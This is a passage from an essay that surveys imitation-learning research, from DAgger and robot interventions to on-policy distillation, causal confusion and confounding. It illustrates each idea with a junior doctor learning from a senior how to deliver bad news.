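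Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, doubt that this is the main reason action chunking works in practice. They note that people use memory when they demonstrate a task, while most robots that copy them see only the last one or two camera images. If a person pauses for two seconds before picking up a table leg, the images look the same throughout the pause. A robot without memory cannot tell whether the pause has just begun or should be over. If it commits to a long series of actions, it can carry the pause through to the end.

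To test this, they trained robots on four simulated tasks, such as attaching a leg to a table, and varied how many actions each robot carried out before looking again. Some robots learned from an expert that relied on the past, and others from a program that chose each action from the current situation alone. Robots that learned from the program generally did best when they looked again after every action. On the table task, measures that reduce compounding error changed the best number of actions between looks much less than changing the expert did. When the robots had a long enough memory, long sequences of actions no longer helped.

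Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in one simulated task, where long sequences helped even though the expert did not rely on the past. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the robot in that test had seen too few demonstrations, which would have made its errors larger. They also note that the expert succeeded only about 70 percent of the time. If engineers keep only the successful runs, the remaining demonstrations may no longer depend only on the current situation. Both explanations are plausible but are still hypotheses.

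Both groups accept that errors can compound, but they disagree about how much each mechanism matters. With several hundred demonstrations and a good memory, compounding error may be too small to justify acting without looking. With few demonstrations, acting without looking may be worthwhile. A nervous junior might likewise benefit from preparing her first three sentences and saying them however the family reacts. But if the prepared part lasts five minutes, she will still be reciting when the daughter reaches the door.

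### Stopping when the demonstrations run out

A learner can also stop when it no longer knows what the expert would do. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, give the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive only on dry, sunny roads. In a blizzard it might attempt an ordinary turn and crash. They want the car to recognize that it has no relevant training and pull over.

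Their method starts from the fact that many different policies may fit the same demonstrations. The learner follows one of them, compares it with a group of others at each step, and stops as soon as one gives a different action. The group can be small, however long the task is. If someone draws 21 policies at random from the same pool, the chance that a particular one of them is the first to depart from the learner's policy is at most 1 in 21. This symmetry implies that about 20 policies are enough if the learner can tolerate stopping too late in 5 percent of cases.

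The learner also needs recordings of the expert in the new setting, although these don't have to include the expert's actions. Dashcam videos from a snowy city, for example, would show where good drivers went without showing how they turned the wheel. Goel and colleagues guarantee that, with enough data of both kinds, the learner will rarely stop in the original setting and will do almost as well as the expert in the new one until it stops.

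They do not count what happens after that. This is reasonable if a car can pull over safely, but a doctor who stops halfway through giving bad news may leave the family worse off than if she had continued badly. If she realizes early enough that she needs help, she could say that she wants to fetch a colleague who knows the case better. Aquinas thought even many people who cannot manage their own affairs could recognize that they need help. But fetching a colleague does not work at nine in the evening, when the senior doctor is away and the daughter is already in the corridor.

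### Which of these settings is moral conduct like?

Some moral choices are discrete. The junior either says the word "cancer" or doesn't, and she either keeps her promise to phone the son or breaks it. Others are matters of degree, such as how long to wait before speaking, or how much to tell a frightened man at once. Aristotle saw anger as a matter of degree too, since he thought people can be too angry, not angry enough, or angry for too long. The reassuring results depend on matching an expert exactly, so they cover only part of what the junior has to learn.

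However, families are often forgiving and will usually ask what she meant if she phrases something badly. Errors also compound only across decisions that affect one another, and she starts afresh with each new family, so her errors don't compound across a career of two thousand conversations. Within a single conversation, most small errors probably have little time to grow.

The assumption that one policy governs every step fits good character quite well. Aristotle's just person acts from a settled character, so the senior should show the same patience in the twentieth minute as in the first. The assumption that the learner can represent the expert is more doubtful. If Athanassoulis is right, learners can't see what a practically wise person sees. A junior who can't yet tell that a man is ashamed can't respond to his shame as the senior does, and watching more of the senior's conversations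 won't help her until she can recognize it.

Lying is the moral case that most resembles an unstable system. Suppose a doctor falsely tells a patient that his scan was fine. She then has to explain why he needs a new drug, and later why a cancer specialist came to see him, and each answer takes more invention than the last. A senior doctor who never lies can't show a junior how to recover from this. The mathematical results therefore give some support to Athanassoulis's advice to learn from people who fall a little short of virtue, but only if those people can recover from their mistakes. A junior who watches a colleague make mistakes and never correct them can learn what to avoid, but she needs to see some corrected to learn how to recover.

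## What does it add when a teacher corrects the learner's own attempts?

The junior most needs to see her own mistakes corrected, because those are the ones she is likely to repeat. In interactive imitation, she leads the conversation and the senior tells her afterwards what he would have said at each point. She has to act, but she does not have to find the right answers by herself.

### Asking the expert afterwards

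Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. They called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the record, as in behavior cloning.
2. The learner performs the task, and a program records every situation it reaches.
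3. The expert says what to do in each of those situations.
4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data.
5. The learner trains again on the whole collection.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a number of rounds, and the engineers keep the version that does best in a test.

Over the rounds, the collection fills up with the situations that this particular learner gets itself into.

In one of the original experiments, a person taught the learner to steer a kart in a racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. When the learner only copied, more laps by the person did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed nothing about recovering. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never after fifteen. The learner was very simple by today's standards, steering by a weighted sum of the colors in a tiny image.

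In the game Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate what would happen next, and it always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner that only copied it often got stuck against obstacles, where it had no example to follow. With DAgger, the learner still got stuck at first, but the planner supplied the correct button presses for those positions, and the learner picked up how to get free. Even then, it covered only about 70 percent of an average stage.

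Correction made less difference when the learner read handwritten words one letter at a time. It used its guess about each letter as one clue to the next, so a wrong guess did little damage. DAgger raised the learner's accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 percent.

The learner in these experiments chose its own actions and faced the situations they led to. It learned from the expert's answers, so it did not need information about how a run turned out, and it suffered no harm when the kart fell. Strictly speaking, it did not need to have made all the mistakes itself, because by round fifteen most of the data came from earlier versions of the learner, which had different policies. Similarly, the junior might learn from hearing the senior correct another nervous first-year doctor, if the two juniors make similar mistakes.

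### What one mistake costs

How much correction can help depends on what engineers call *recoverability*. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* defines it as the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause, in any situation, if the expert makes every decision after it. If the senior could always take over from the junior and get the conversation back on course within three steps, this loss, *u*, would be 3.

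Ross and colleagues use *u* to limit how much worse the learner does than the expert. Imagine that the expert performs a whole task of 100 steps. Then imagine that the learner takes the first step and the expert takes the rest, then that the learner takes the first two, and so on until the learner does everything. Each version differs from the one before at a single step. At that step, the learner departs from the expert with an average probability of ε, and doing so costs at most *u*. Adding up the differences over *T* steps gives

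extra cost ≤ *u* × *T* × ε

With *u* = 3, *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.3 steps, the same figure as in the last section for a learner that soon gets back on course.

However, ε now covers all the situations the learner itself reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes, where a learner that has only watched might err at every step. DAgger reduces such errors, provided that some single policy can do well in all these situations. The number of rounds the guarantee requires also grows roughly with *u* × *T*, although the kart needed only fifteen.

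Some mistakes cannot be undone. If the junior mentions the cancer in front of a brother whom the patient did not want told, the senior can't make him forget it. If every mistake is like this, the limit is no better than for a learner that only copies. The calculation also leaves out the damage and work that practice can involve. The game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall, but as Gao and colleagues note, a real robot's failures can damage things, and people often have to reset the scene before it can try again.

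The expert also has to be available. In each round of the Mario experiment, the learner collected about 5,000 situations, and the expert could respond to them all because it was a program. A senior doctor cannot answer that many questions. Most of the neurology trainees in the Brazilian survey had never received any feedback on such conversations.

### Robots whose operators step in

Engineers often save the expert's time by having a person supervise a robot and take over only when it gets into trouble. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the data that robots learn from, the operator then records corrections at the difficult points instead of additional full demonstrations. These corrections cover failures and recoveries that are rare in the original data.

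Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recova*, used this approach on four robot workstations. The robots first learned in a simulated copy of the workstation. On the real workstations, a program monitored them through cameras and called a person when a robot was stuck and had no working way to recover. Over several rounds, the average success rate on four tasks rose from 23.8 to 77.5 percent. On one task, people had to step in 87.5 percent of the time in the first round and not at all in the fourth.

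The policy that normally did the task could not recover from some failures. For example, a ring could catch on the tip of a peg, and trying again would leave it there until someone pushed it down. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second policy just for recoveries, which raised success to 87.5 percent. So whether a mistake is recoverable depends partly on which policy takes over.

The robots also gained a lot of real-world experience during these rounds, including records of their own successes, so correction does not account for all of the improvement. A better comparison is between robots that learn from corrections and robots that learn from ordinary demonstrations. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, found that corrections improved performance by an average of 19 percent across three long tasks for robotic hands. *DexHiL* (2026) reports that a robot hand pulled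 out a tissue in 19 of 20 attempts after three rounds of corrections, compared with 15 of 20 without them. With so few attempts, some of the difference may be luck.

How the teacher takes over also matters. An operator's fingers rarely match the position of the robot's, so the robot's hand can jerk into a new pose when the operator takes control. Li, Huang and colleagues avoided this by blending the operator's movements with the robot's own. *ROVE* (2026), which describes a training method for humanoid robots, treats human interventions as varying in quality and cites evidence that a badly matched takeover can leave a robot performing worse. A senior doctor who interrupts a junior doctor mid-sentence may also alarm the family and create a situation that neither doctor would have created alone.

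### Language models that grade each other's words

Language models can get similar correction from other language models. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes its own answer to a problem. A teacher model, usually a stronger one, then calculates the probability it would have given each token (a word or part of a word), based on everything the student wrote before it. In a common version, each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If both gave a word a 50 percent chance, the score is zero. If the teacher instead gave it 1 percent, the score is about −3.9, and training makes the student less likely to write that word there again.

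*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, credits DAgger as an inspiration and compares on-policy distillation to having a coach grade every move in a beginner's own chess games. It compares copying to watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

The same article reproduces results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. After training on teachers' outputs alone, a student scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition math problems. Adding on-policy distillation raised the score to 74.4 percent. Adding reinforcement learning instead raised it to 67.6 percent and took about ten times as much computing. Thinking Machines raised a similar student's score from 60 to 70 percent by correcting its attempts at about 77,000 problems. The student had already copied answers to 400,000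 problems, and by extending a trend line, the company estimated that reaching 70 percent through copying alone would have taken about two million. In both cases, the correction came after a great deal of copying.

A more controlled comparison found much less benefit. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small student models on answers written by either the student or the teacher, and kept the rest of the training the same. On medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, the best average accuracy was 72 percent with the students' own answers and 73 percent with the teacher's. On a harder version of the arithmetic puzzle, accuracy was 10 to 15 percent higher with the students' own answers, but this advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

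The measure of the gap between student and teacher mattered more than who wrote the answers. One measure mainly penalizes a student for giving low probability to words that the teacher favors, and students trained with it scored 71 to 73 percent whoever wrote the answers. The other mainly penalizes a student for favoring words that the teacher would avoid, and scores with it ranged from 35 to 72 percent. But the second measure had one advantage when students trained on their own answers. When Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish, these students mostly kept reasoning in English, while nearly all the others switched to Spanish. A junior corrected by a senior may likewise learn from him without picking up his mannerisms.

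Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that how much correction helps depends on whether the student can match the expert. They improved a model by reinforcement learning and then had the original version learn from the improved one. The student could match this expert, since the two were the same model with different amounts of training. Copying alone brought it to the expert's level, and correction added nothing. When students copied experts they could not match, they fell well short of the expert's level.

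In that second case, watching is limited because the expert may hardly ever give the kind of answer that the student is able to learn. This problem is separate from errors building up, since it exists even when there is only one decision to make. For instance, the senior can rely on silence, so he never uses the plain opening that would suit the junior, and she will not see it however long she watches. If she tries it herself, he can tell her that it works.

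Correction may also help when the expert makes mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that a learner who has only an unreliable expert's records can need exponentially more of them to do as well as that expert would without the mistakes. They offer this as one reason on-policy distillation can do better than copying.

### When the correction is poor

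A teacher can go along with a mistake instead of correcting it. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on problems the students often got wrong. Accuracy fell in all eight versions of the experiment, even though the students came to resemble the teacher more closely. If training had no effect, accuracy would fall in all eight less than 1% of the time. The main test had only 30 problems, so the size of the decline is uncertain. With a weaker student and easier problems, the same method raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points.

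Yang and colleagues think this happened because the teacher scores each word given what the student has already written. Once the student has made a mistake, the most probable next words may be the ones that follow from it. Thinking Machines gives the example of a student that counts the ice cubes in a frying pan and forgets that they melt. The teacher penalized the words that led to the error but not the wrong answer, which was predictable by then. A senior doctor can do the same when correcting a junior. If the junior assumes that a family wants survival figures, the senior doctor may help her phrase them more gently and never ask whether the family wanted them.

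A teacher that solves problems well may still guide students poorly, but it can learn to guide them better. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) describes training a teacher to solve problems starting from students' unfinished attempts before it grades anyone.

Another weakness appears when a teacher grades one step at a time. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, studied models that carry out tasks in simulated homes, shops and science laboratories. They had the teacher take over at moments when an untrained student differed most from it. In the science tasks, the teacher then succeeded 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for the student. The teacher also did better in the other two settings, though by less, and it still failed more than half the time in all three.

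When the same teacher only graded the student, it graded delay too leniently. Looking once more before acting is reasonable each time, but the student had a limited number of turns, and after training it ran out of them in a third of the household and science tasks and in over half of the shopping tasks. Zhao and Yu then trained the teacher to grade as it would if it had just seen a successful way to finish, and the student's success rate in the household tasks rose from 66 to 82 percent. A senior who comments on the junior's sentences one by one might make the same mistake, approving each further question to the family as considerate even though, after half an hour, the junior still has not told them.

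Correction can even undo what a learner has found out alone. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model that had improved through reinforcement learning, using the version from before that improvement as its teacher. The student fell back almost exactly to its old level. A larger teacher from the same family had the same effect, although it scored slightly higher than the student. They conclude that a good teacher needs to offer something new to the student and reason in a compatible way. So when the junior has found an opening that works better for her than the senior's does, the senior should be careful about correcting it.

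### Can a learner whom someone always corrects decide alone?

Doctors have long learned under supervision, and the body that accredits residency programs in the United States distinguishes several levels of it. At the closest level, the supervisor is with the trainee and the patient. At the next, the supervisor is elsewhere but immediately available, and at the loosest, the supervisor reviews the case afterwards and gives feedback. DAgger in its simplest form resembles the loosest level, because the learner finishes every attempt by itself, while the robots' operators work more like a supervisor in the room.

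A teacher's presence in the room protects the patient, but it can keep the trainee from meeting some of the situations she most needs to meet. In one version of DAgger, the expert takes control at random for some of the steps. If the expert has a 5 percent chance of taking over at each step, the learner completes 100 steps unaided in only about 0.6 percent of its attempts, so it rarely finds out where its own choices would have led by the end. DAgger's guarantee therefore requires the expert's average share of control to shrink toward zero as the rounds go on.

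Early help is still useful. In the Mario experiment, the learner got slightly further when the expert's share of control halved every round than when the expert stopped taking control after the first. Ross and colleagues suggest this was because the expert freed Mario when he was stuck, so the learner saw more of the game. When the share fell by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower. Similarly, if the senior takes over every conversation at the junior's first mistake, the junior may never learn how to end one.

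People can also wait for a supervisor's help, while DAgger's learner has to choose an action whenever it is in control. The junior can say "I'm afraid the scan" and pause, and the senior will finish the sentence. Both may believe she led the conversation. In Aquinas's terms, she has practiced taking counsel and judging, but she has left the commanding to him. Aquinas counted readiness to be taught as part of prudence, but it does not replace practice in commanding.

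A supervisor can prevent this without leaving her to discover everything alone. He could stay silent unless she is about to make a mistake that nobody can put right, and discuss the rest with her afterwards. Later he could wait in the corridor, and eventually at home by the phone. She would make the decisions, but he would still supply many of the answers and prevent the worst consequences. Liu and colleagues' robots eventually did one task without anyone having to step in, but people had already shown them how to do it. A junior who no longer needs help with familiar conversations may still need it when a family asks for something new to her, and the senior may not know the answer either.

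## Can someone who only watches learn what causes what?

When a family asks for something new, the junior has to predict how each possible answer would affect them. She has some evidence, because she has watched the senior for three months and seen how well many of his families coped. But she has seen only what followed the answers he chose to give, and his choice depended on the family.

Suppose he speaks bluntly to families who look composed and gently to families who look shaken. Half of all families look composed, and 90 percent of those cope however he puts the news. Shaken families cope 70 percent of the time if he is gentle, but would cope only 30 percent of the time if he were blunt. The junior notes how he spoke and whether each family coped. She leaves out how they looked because she has not learned to notice it.

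Her notes show that 90 percent of families coped after a blunt conversation and 70 percent after a gentle one, so bluntness seems to work better. Then she starts to lead conversations herself, and tosses a coin each time to decide how to speak. Now each way of speaking reaches both kinds of family equally often:

blunt: ½ × 90% + ½ × 30% = 60%

gentle: ½ × 90% + ½ × 70% = 80%

She drew the wrong conclusion from her notes because the senior was blunt only with families who would have coped anyway. The family's look is a *confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the senior's choice and the outcome. Watching ten thousand conversations would not have helped, since she would have found the same 90 and 70 percent, only more precisely.

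The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for this difference. P(cope | blunt), which is 90 percent, is the share of families who cope among those the senior spoke to bluntly. P(cope | *do*(blunt)), which is 60 percent, is the share who would cope if someone made the conversation blunt regardless of how the family looked. The junior can get the first figure by *conditioning* on what the senior did, but the second requires someone to *intervene* or find another way to work out what an intervention would do.

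| What the junior does when she is alone | Families who cope |
|---|---|
| Is always blunt, as her notes suggest | 60% |
| Is blunt half the time, like the senior, but without reading faces | 70% |
| Is always gentle | 80% |
| Reads faces and does what the senior would do | 80% |

Seeing results usually helps onlookers, but here it makes the junior worse off than if she had just copied how often the senior is blunt.

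But she would record the same 60 and 80 percent if she watched the senior toss the coin. So she does not need to choose the act herself, but someone has to choose it in a way that does not depend on how the family looks.

Even experiments that assign treatments by coin toss leave some questions about causes open. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, seeing, doing and imagining, and says that answering a question takes information from its own level or a higher one. Imagining concerns what would have happened if something had been different. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of someone who took an aspirin and wonders whether it stopped their headache.

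Suppose the junior is blunt with a shaken family, they do not cope, and she wonders whether they would have coped if she had been gentle. She knows from the coin tosses that 30 percent of shaken families cope with bluntness and 70 percent with gentleness, but not whether the families who cope with bluntness would also cope with gentleness. If they all would, the chance that gentleness would have helped this family cope is 40 out of 70, or about 57 percent. If none would, it is 100 percent. So even though she chose how to act and saw the result, she can't tell how much difference her choice made to this family.

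### Working out causes without acting

An onlooker can sometimes calculate the effect of an action from what she has seen. Suppose the junior learns to read faces, and the senior is inconsistent, so that one time in ten he is gentle with a composed family or blunt with a shaken one. Overall, she still sees more families cope after bluntness (84 percent) than after gentleness (72 percent). But when she sorts her notes by how the families looked, composed families coped equally well either way, and shaken families coped much less often after bluntness. Giving the two groups equal weight, she gets 60 percent for bluntness and 80 percent for gentleness, the same figures the coin gave. This works if his lapses have nothing to do with how the family would have coped, but if he never lapses, she can't compare the two approaches within either group.

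She can even manage without reading faces if something unrelated to the families changes how he speaks. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) explains the idea with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a program that learns from sales records may conclude that higher prices sell more tickets. But fuel costs also change prices, and they affect sales only through the price. The program can therefore estimate the effect of a price rise from how sales change when fuel costs push prices up. Statisticians call a factor like fuel costs an *instrumental variable*.

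For the junior, it could be a clinic that runs late. Suppose the senior is blunt with everyone on those days, and that 60 percent of families cope, compared with 80 percent on ordinary days. Only the half he would normally have spoken to gently are treated differently, so the whole drop of 20 points comes from them. Bluntness must therefore lower their rate of coping by 40 points, which is correct, even though she never noticed the families' faces or spoke to them herself. This assumes that lateness harms families only by making him blunt, but people who have waited two hours may cope worse however he speaks to them. Shao warns that real data often don't meet such assumptions. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) extends the method to hidden factors that affect a long series of actions, as a bad mood might affect a whole conversation.

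### Braking because the brake light is on

A learner can also go wrong by noticing too much. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a program that learns to drive from video of a human driver. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. When the program drives by itself, the light stays off until the program brakes, so it does nothing when a pedestrian steps out. A program that could not see the dashboard would have had to learn when to brake from what was on the road, such as the pedestrian.

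Suppose the senior moves the tissues closer whenever he has decided to be gentle. The junior may learn to speak gently when the tissues are close. She would predict his behavior almost perfectly, but her cue would be missing when she worked alone, since nobody would have moved the tissues. This is a kind of distribution shift, because his own actions produced the cue.

A false cue can share a cause with the expert's action rather than be an effect of it. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a gust of wind makes something visible point east and also makes the expert turn right. A learner that can't sense the gust mistakes the pointing for the reason the expert turned.

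De Haan and colleagues tested the problem by adding the expert's previous action to what the learner saw, for example as a small number in the corner of an Atari game. These learners needed many more demonstrations to do as well as learners without the addition, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better but scored lower when they played. In an earlier driving experiment, a program that also received the car's recent path predicted the driver better but had about twice as many collisions, although the numbers varied a lot.

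To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could drive or play using any subset of the available cues. They then let it act with different subsets and kept the cues that went with high scores. In two simple control tasks, after a few dozen attempts it did nearly as well as a learner that had never been given the false cue. The demonstrations had already taught it how to act on each subset, so it needed practice only to find out which one to trust. Asking the expert about selected situations also helped in these two tasks, but in the Atari games only acting helped.

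Researchers have since found remedies that need less practice, or none. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with the most common false cue, the expert's previous action, which predicts the next one well because people mostly carry on with what they are doing. Engineers who know which cue to suspect can train the learner not to rely on it, without the learner having to act during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues use the fact that engineers can usually choose the situation in which a task starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a cue that influenced the expert. Someone still has to intervene, but it need not be the learner. In the hospital, a colleague could put the tissues close before the senior came in, and the junior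 could watch whether he spoke any differently.

### Taking one's own action as evidence

When an expert knows something that the records leave out, a program that learns from those records can become overconfident in its own choices. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The program's records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Every opened box in the records contains a prize, so when the program picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

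The program's prediction would be correct if the expert had opened the box, because the expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is. Its own choice is not evidence of anything. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a *delusion*, and show that a program avoids it by treating its own past actions as interventions and learning only from their effects. (They compare this to a signal by which the brain is thought to warn the senses of the body's own movements, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.)

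A delusion can persist despite bad results. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knew which was best and played it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose a program that copies this expert plays machine 3 and loses. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20 percent to about 8 percent. But if the program treats the choice as the expert's, the probability rises to 33 percent, because an expert who plays machine 3 probably has a good reason. In one run, such a program played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. The program got stuck on a wrong machine in two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show. A program that treated its choices as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three.

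The junior could make this mistake if she knew that the senior was blunt only with families who could take it, but didn't know how he recognized them. If she began bluntly because she was nervous, she might carry on as if this family had turned out to be able to take it.

Ortega and colleagues propose that the expert correct every step the learner takes, as in DAgger. A learner that can copy the expert exactly usually has less need of DAgger, but here the error remains no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees. The problem largely disappears if the learner can see enough to work out what the expert knew.

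In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), a model loses a delusion without an expert's help. The task was to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, but the other five changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. A model trained on the experts' games expected the lock to open once it had flipped those five switches, as it always had for the experts. After further training on its own attempts, a measure of this false expectation fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while the share of games in which it found the full code barely rose, from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. The model had learned from its own attempts that its guesses at the code were unreliable, which it could not have learned from the experts' games because the experts always knew the code.

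Douglas and colleagues also describe a card game in which the confounder is the player's skill. A player picks hearts or diamonds three times. Three diamonds always win, sequences that start with a heart win half the time, and all other sequences lose. Among people who pick at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, because most of them pick a heart later. A model that copies the winners will therefore start with a heart two times out of three, even if it would have played the remaining diamonds correctly. The junior might also avoid a good first move because the colleagues she saw use it made mistakes afterwards.

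Newer language models show related weaknesses. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers a model's record contained, the more mistakes it made next, and this happened in larger models too. One explanation is that a model trained to continue text predicts more errors after a record full of them. But models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models often repeat a command they have just seen fail, and attributes this to the command's wording still being in their context rather than to the error message.

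Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped models partway through tasks in simulated apps and changed their records. When a step had not taken effect, models completed 45 percent of tasks if the record showed a failure and 28 percent if it showed a success. This is not quite a delusion in Ortega's sense, because the report came from the app, which a model can reasonably trust. A second experiment comes closer. After a model entered a wrong value, the researchers rewrote the record as if it had entered the right one. The next model to take over got 44 percent of the remaining entries right, compared with 50 percent when the record was left unchanged. Adding a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the same correct value raised the figure to 66 percent, from 51 percent with an empty note. A learner working from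 someone else's record therefore does better if the mistakes are still in it, with corrections beside them.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

In all these failures, the learner has seen the expert's choices but not what the expert based them on. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if the records show an expert finding things out. They compare the learner to someone who reads about past experiments in a textbook and then has to do new ones.

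Lampinen and colleagues had a learner watch an expert deal with systems of five variables, A to E, which affected one another in different ways and with different strengths in each system. The expert first set each variable in turn and saw what changed, then used what it had found to make one particular variable as high as possible. The learner only copied records of this, and D had no effect on E in any of the systems it saw. The researchers then gave it new systems in which D had a strong effect on E, and asked it to raise E. It ran the experiments, discovered the effect and used it to come close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's method better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had worked best so far.

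A harder version had ten variables, but only five mattered each time, and a signal showed which five. The learner experimented on just those five, even in combinations it had never seen anyone test.

This was possible because the records contained interventions and the learner could act when it met a new system. The interventions showed it what happened when someone set a variable, not just which variables tended to rise together. In a follow-up test, watching the new system without intervening was not enough. So the learner learned how to discover causes entirely from others, but it still had to act to discover the causes in a new system.

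It also mattered that the expert in these records worked out each system only from results that the learner could see too, whereas the expert with the slot machines already knew which machine was best. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) supports this explanation. Its language models learned from 32,000 records of a program that chose among slot machines using only the payouts so far, and they did about as well as the program.

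The junior can therefore learn a good deal by watching how the senior finds out what a family needs. He asks whether they want to hear everything now, waits, and changes his approach if they look away. She can use the same method with a family unlike any of his, as long as she is the one talking to them. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their systems were small and simple, and that learning by acting is often more efficient.

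This bears on what language models can learn from text. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system that learns only from observational data can never get beyond seeing, and counts nearly all current language models among such systems. Observational data alone cannot settle what an intervention would do. But text is not purely observational, because people write about what they did and what happened as a result, and a report of an experiment still gives its reader evidence from an intervention.

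Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested this with an invented language that described 59,049 small causal systems. For most of them, a model was trained on both the results of interventions and answers to questions about what would have happened otherwise. For 1,000 systems it was given only the results, and it could still answer the questions almost perfectly. This shows that a model can learn, by predicting text, to get from the results of interventions to what would have happened otherwise. It doesn't show how well models reason about families, because the model had learned from the other systems how to answer such questions, and all the systems were of one simple type. Pearl has also changed his mind about whether programs are limited to seeing. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that the old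 restriction no longer held, because text can contain information about the higher levels, doing and imagining.

### What the expert can explain

Text also contains explanations, which can help a learner distinguish causes that it couldn't distinguish from the records alone. In another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the right object always stood out in color, shape and texture at once, so nobody could tell from the choices which feature mattered. Some learners also had to predict explanations that mentioned only color, only shape or only texture. When different objects later stood out in different ways, these learners chose by the feature their explanations had mentioned.

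The senior can do the same for the junior by remarking in the corridor, "They looked steady, so I just told them." The junior then knows that her notes need another column, for how steady people looked. The remark gives her the kind of reason Ortega and colleagues mean when they conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions."

But he can tell her only what he knows. If he responds to faces without realizing it, his own experience has misled him just as her notes misled her, and he may sincerely advise her to be blunt. He chose every word himself and saw how each family coped, but he always based his choice on the same cue.

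Even if he knows exactly what he is doing, he has never been blunt with a shaken family, so he can only guess how badly it would go. Pearl makes a similar point about programs that learn chess by trial and error. After many games, they can identify which of two moves wins more often, but they cannot predict how a third, untried move would do unless they also have a model of what causes what.

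## What do language models gain from trial and error beyond human records?

A language model in pre-training learns almost entirely by watching others. Its training text describes surgeons, generals and people with bad news to deliver, but never shows what the model's own words would lead to, because the text continues as the human author wrote it, whatever the model predicted. A chess program, by contrast, can test an untried move by playing it.

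Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, so researchers can take a learner that has never acted, let it practice, and measure what changes, which they can't do with people. Some researchers expect practice to take models far beyond what people have written down. Others think human records already contain most of what a model needs, and that practice mainly helps the model use what it learned from them.

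### The case for going beyond human records

Two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. They think it is unlikely to produce more than that in fields such as mathematics and science. Most of the text that could still improve a strong model has been used already or soon will be, they argue, and no existing text contains a theorem that nobody has proved. (Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) presents a talk in which Sutton took up the same theme.)

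Human records also contain human mistakes. Silver and Sutton imagine a model that had learned to reason from people who lived 5,000 years ago, and so explained physical events by spirits. To get past such explanations, people had to test guesses about the world. A model that only reads would be limited to what its sources believed.

Their main example of practice is AlphaProof, a program that writes mathematical proofs. It began with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through trial and error with software that checks proofs. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

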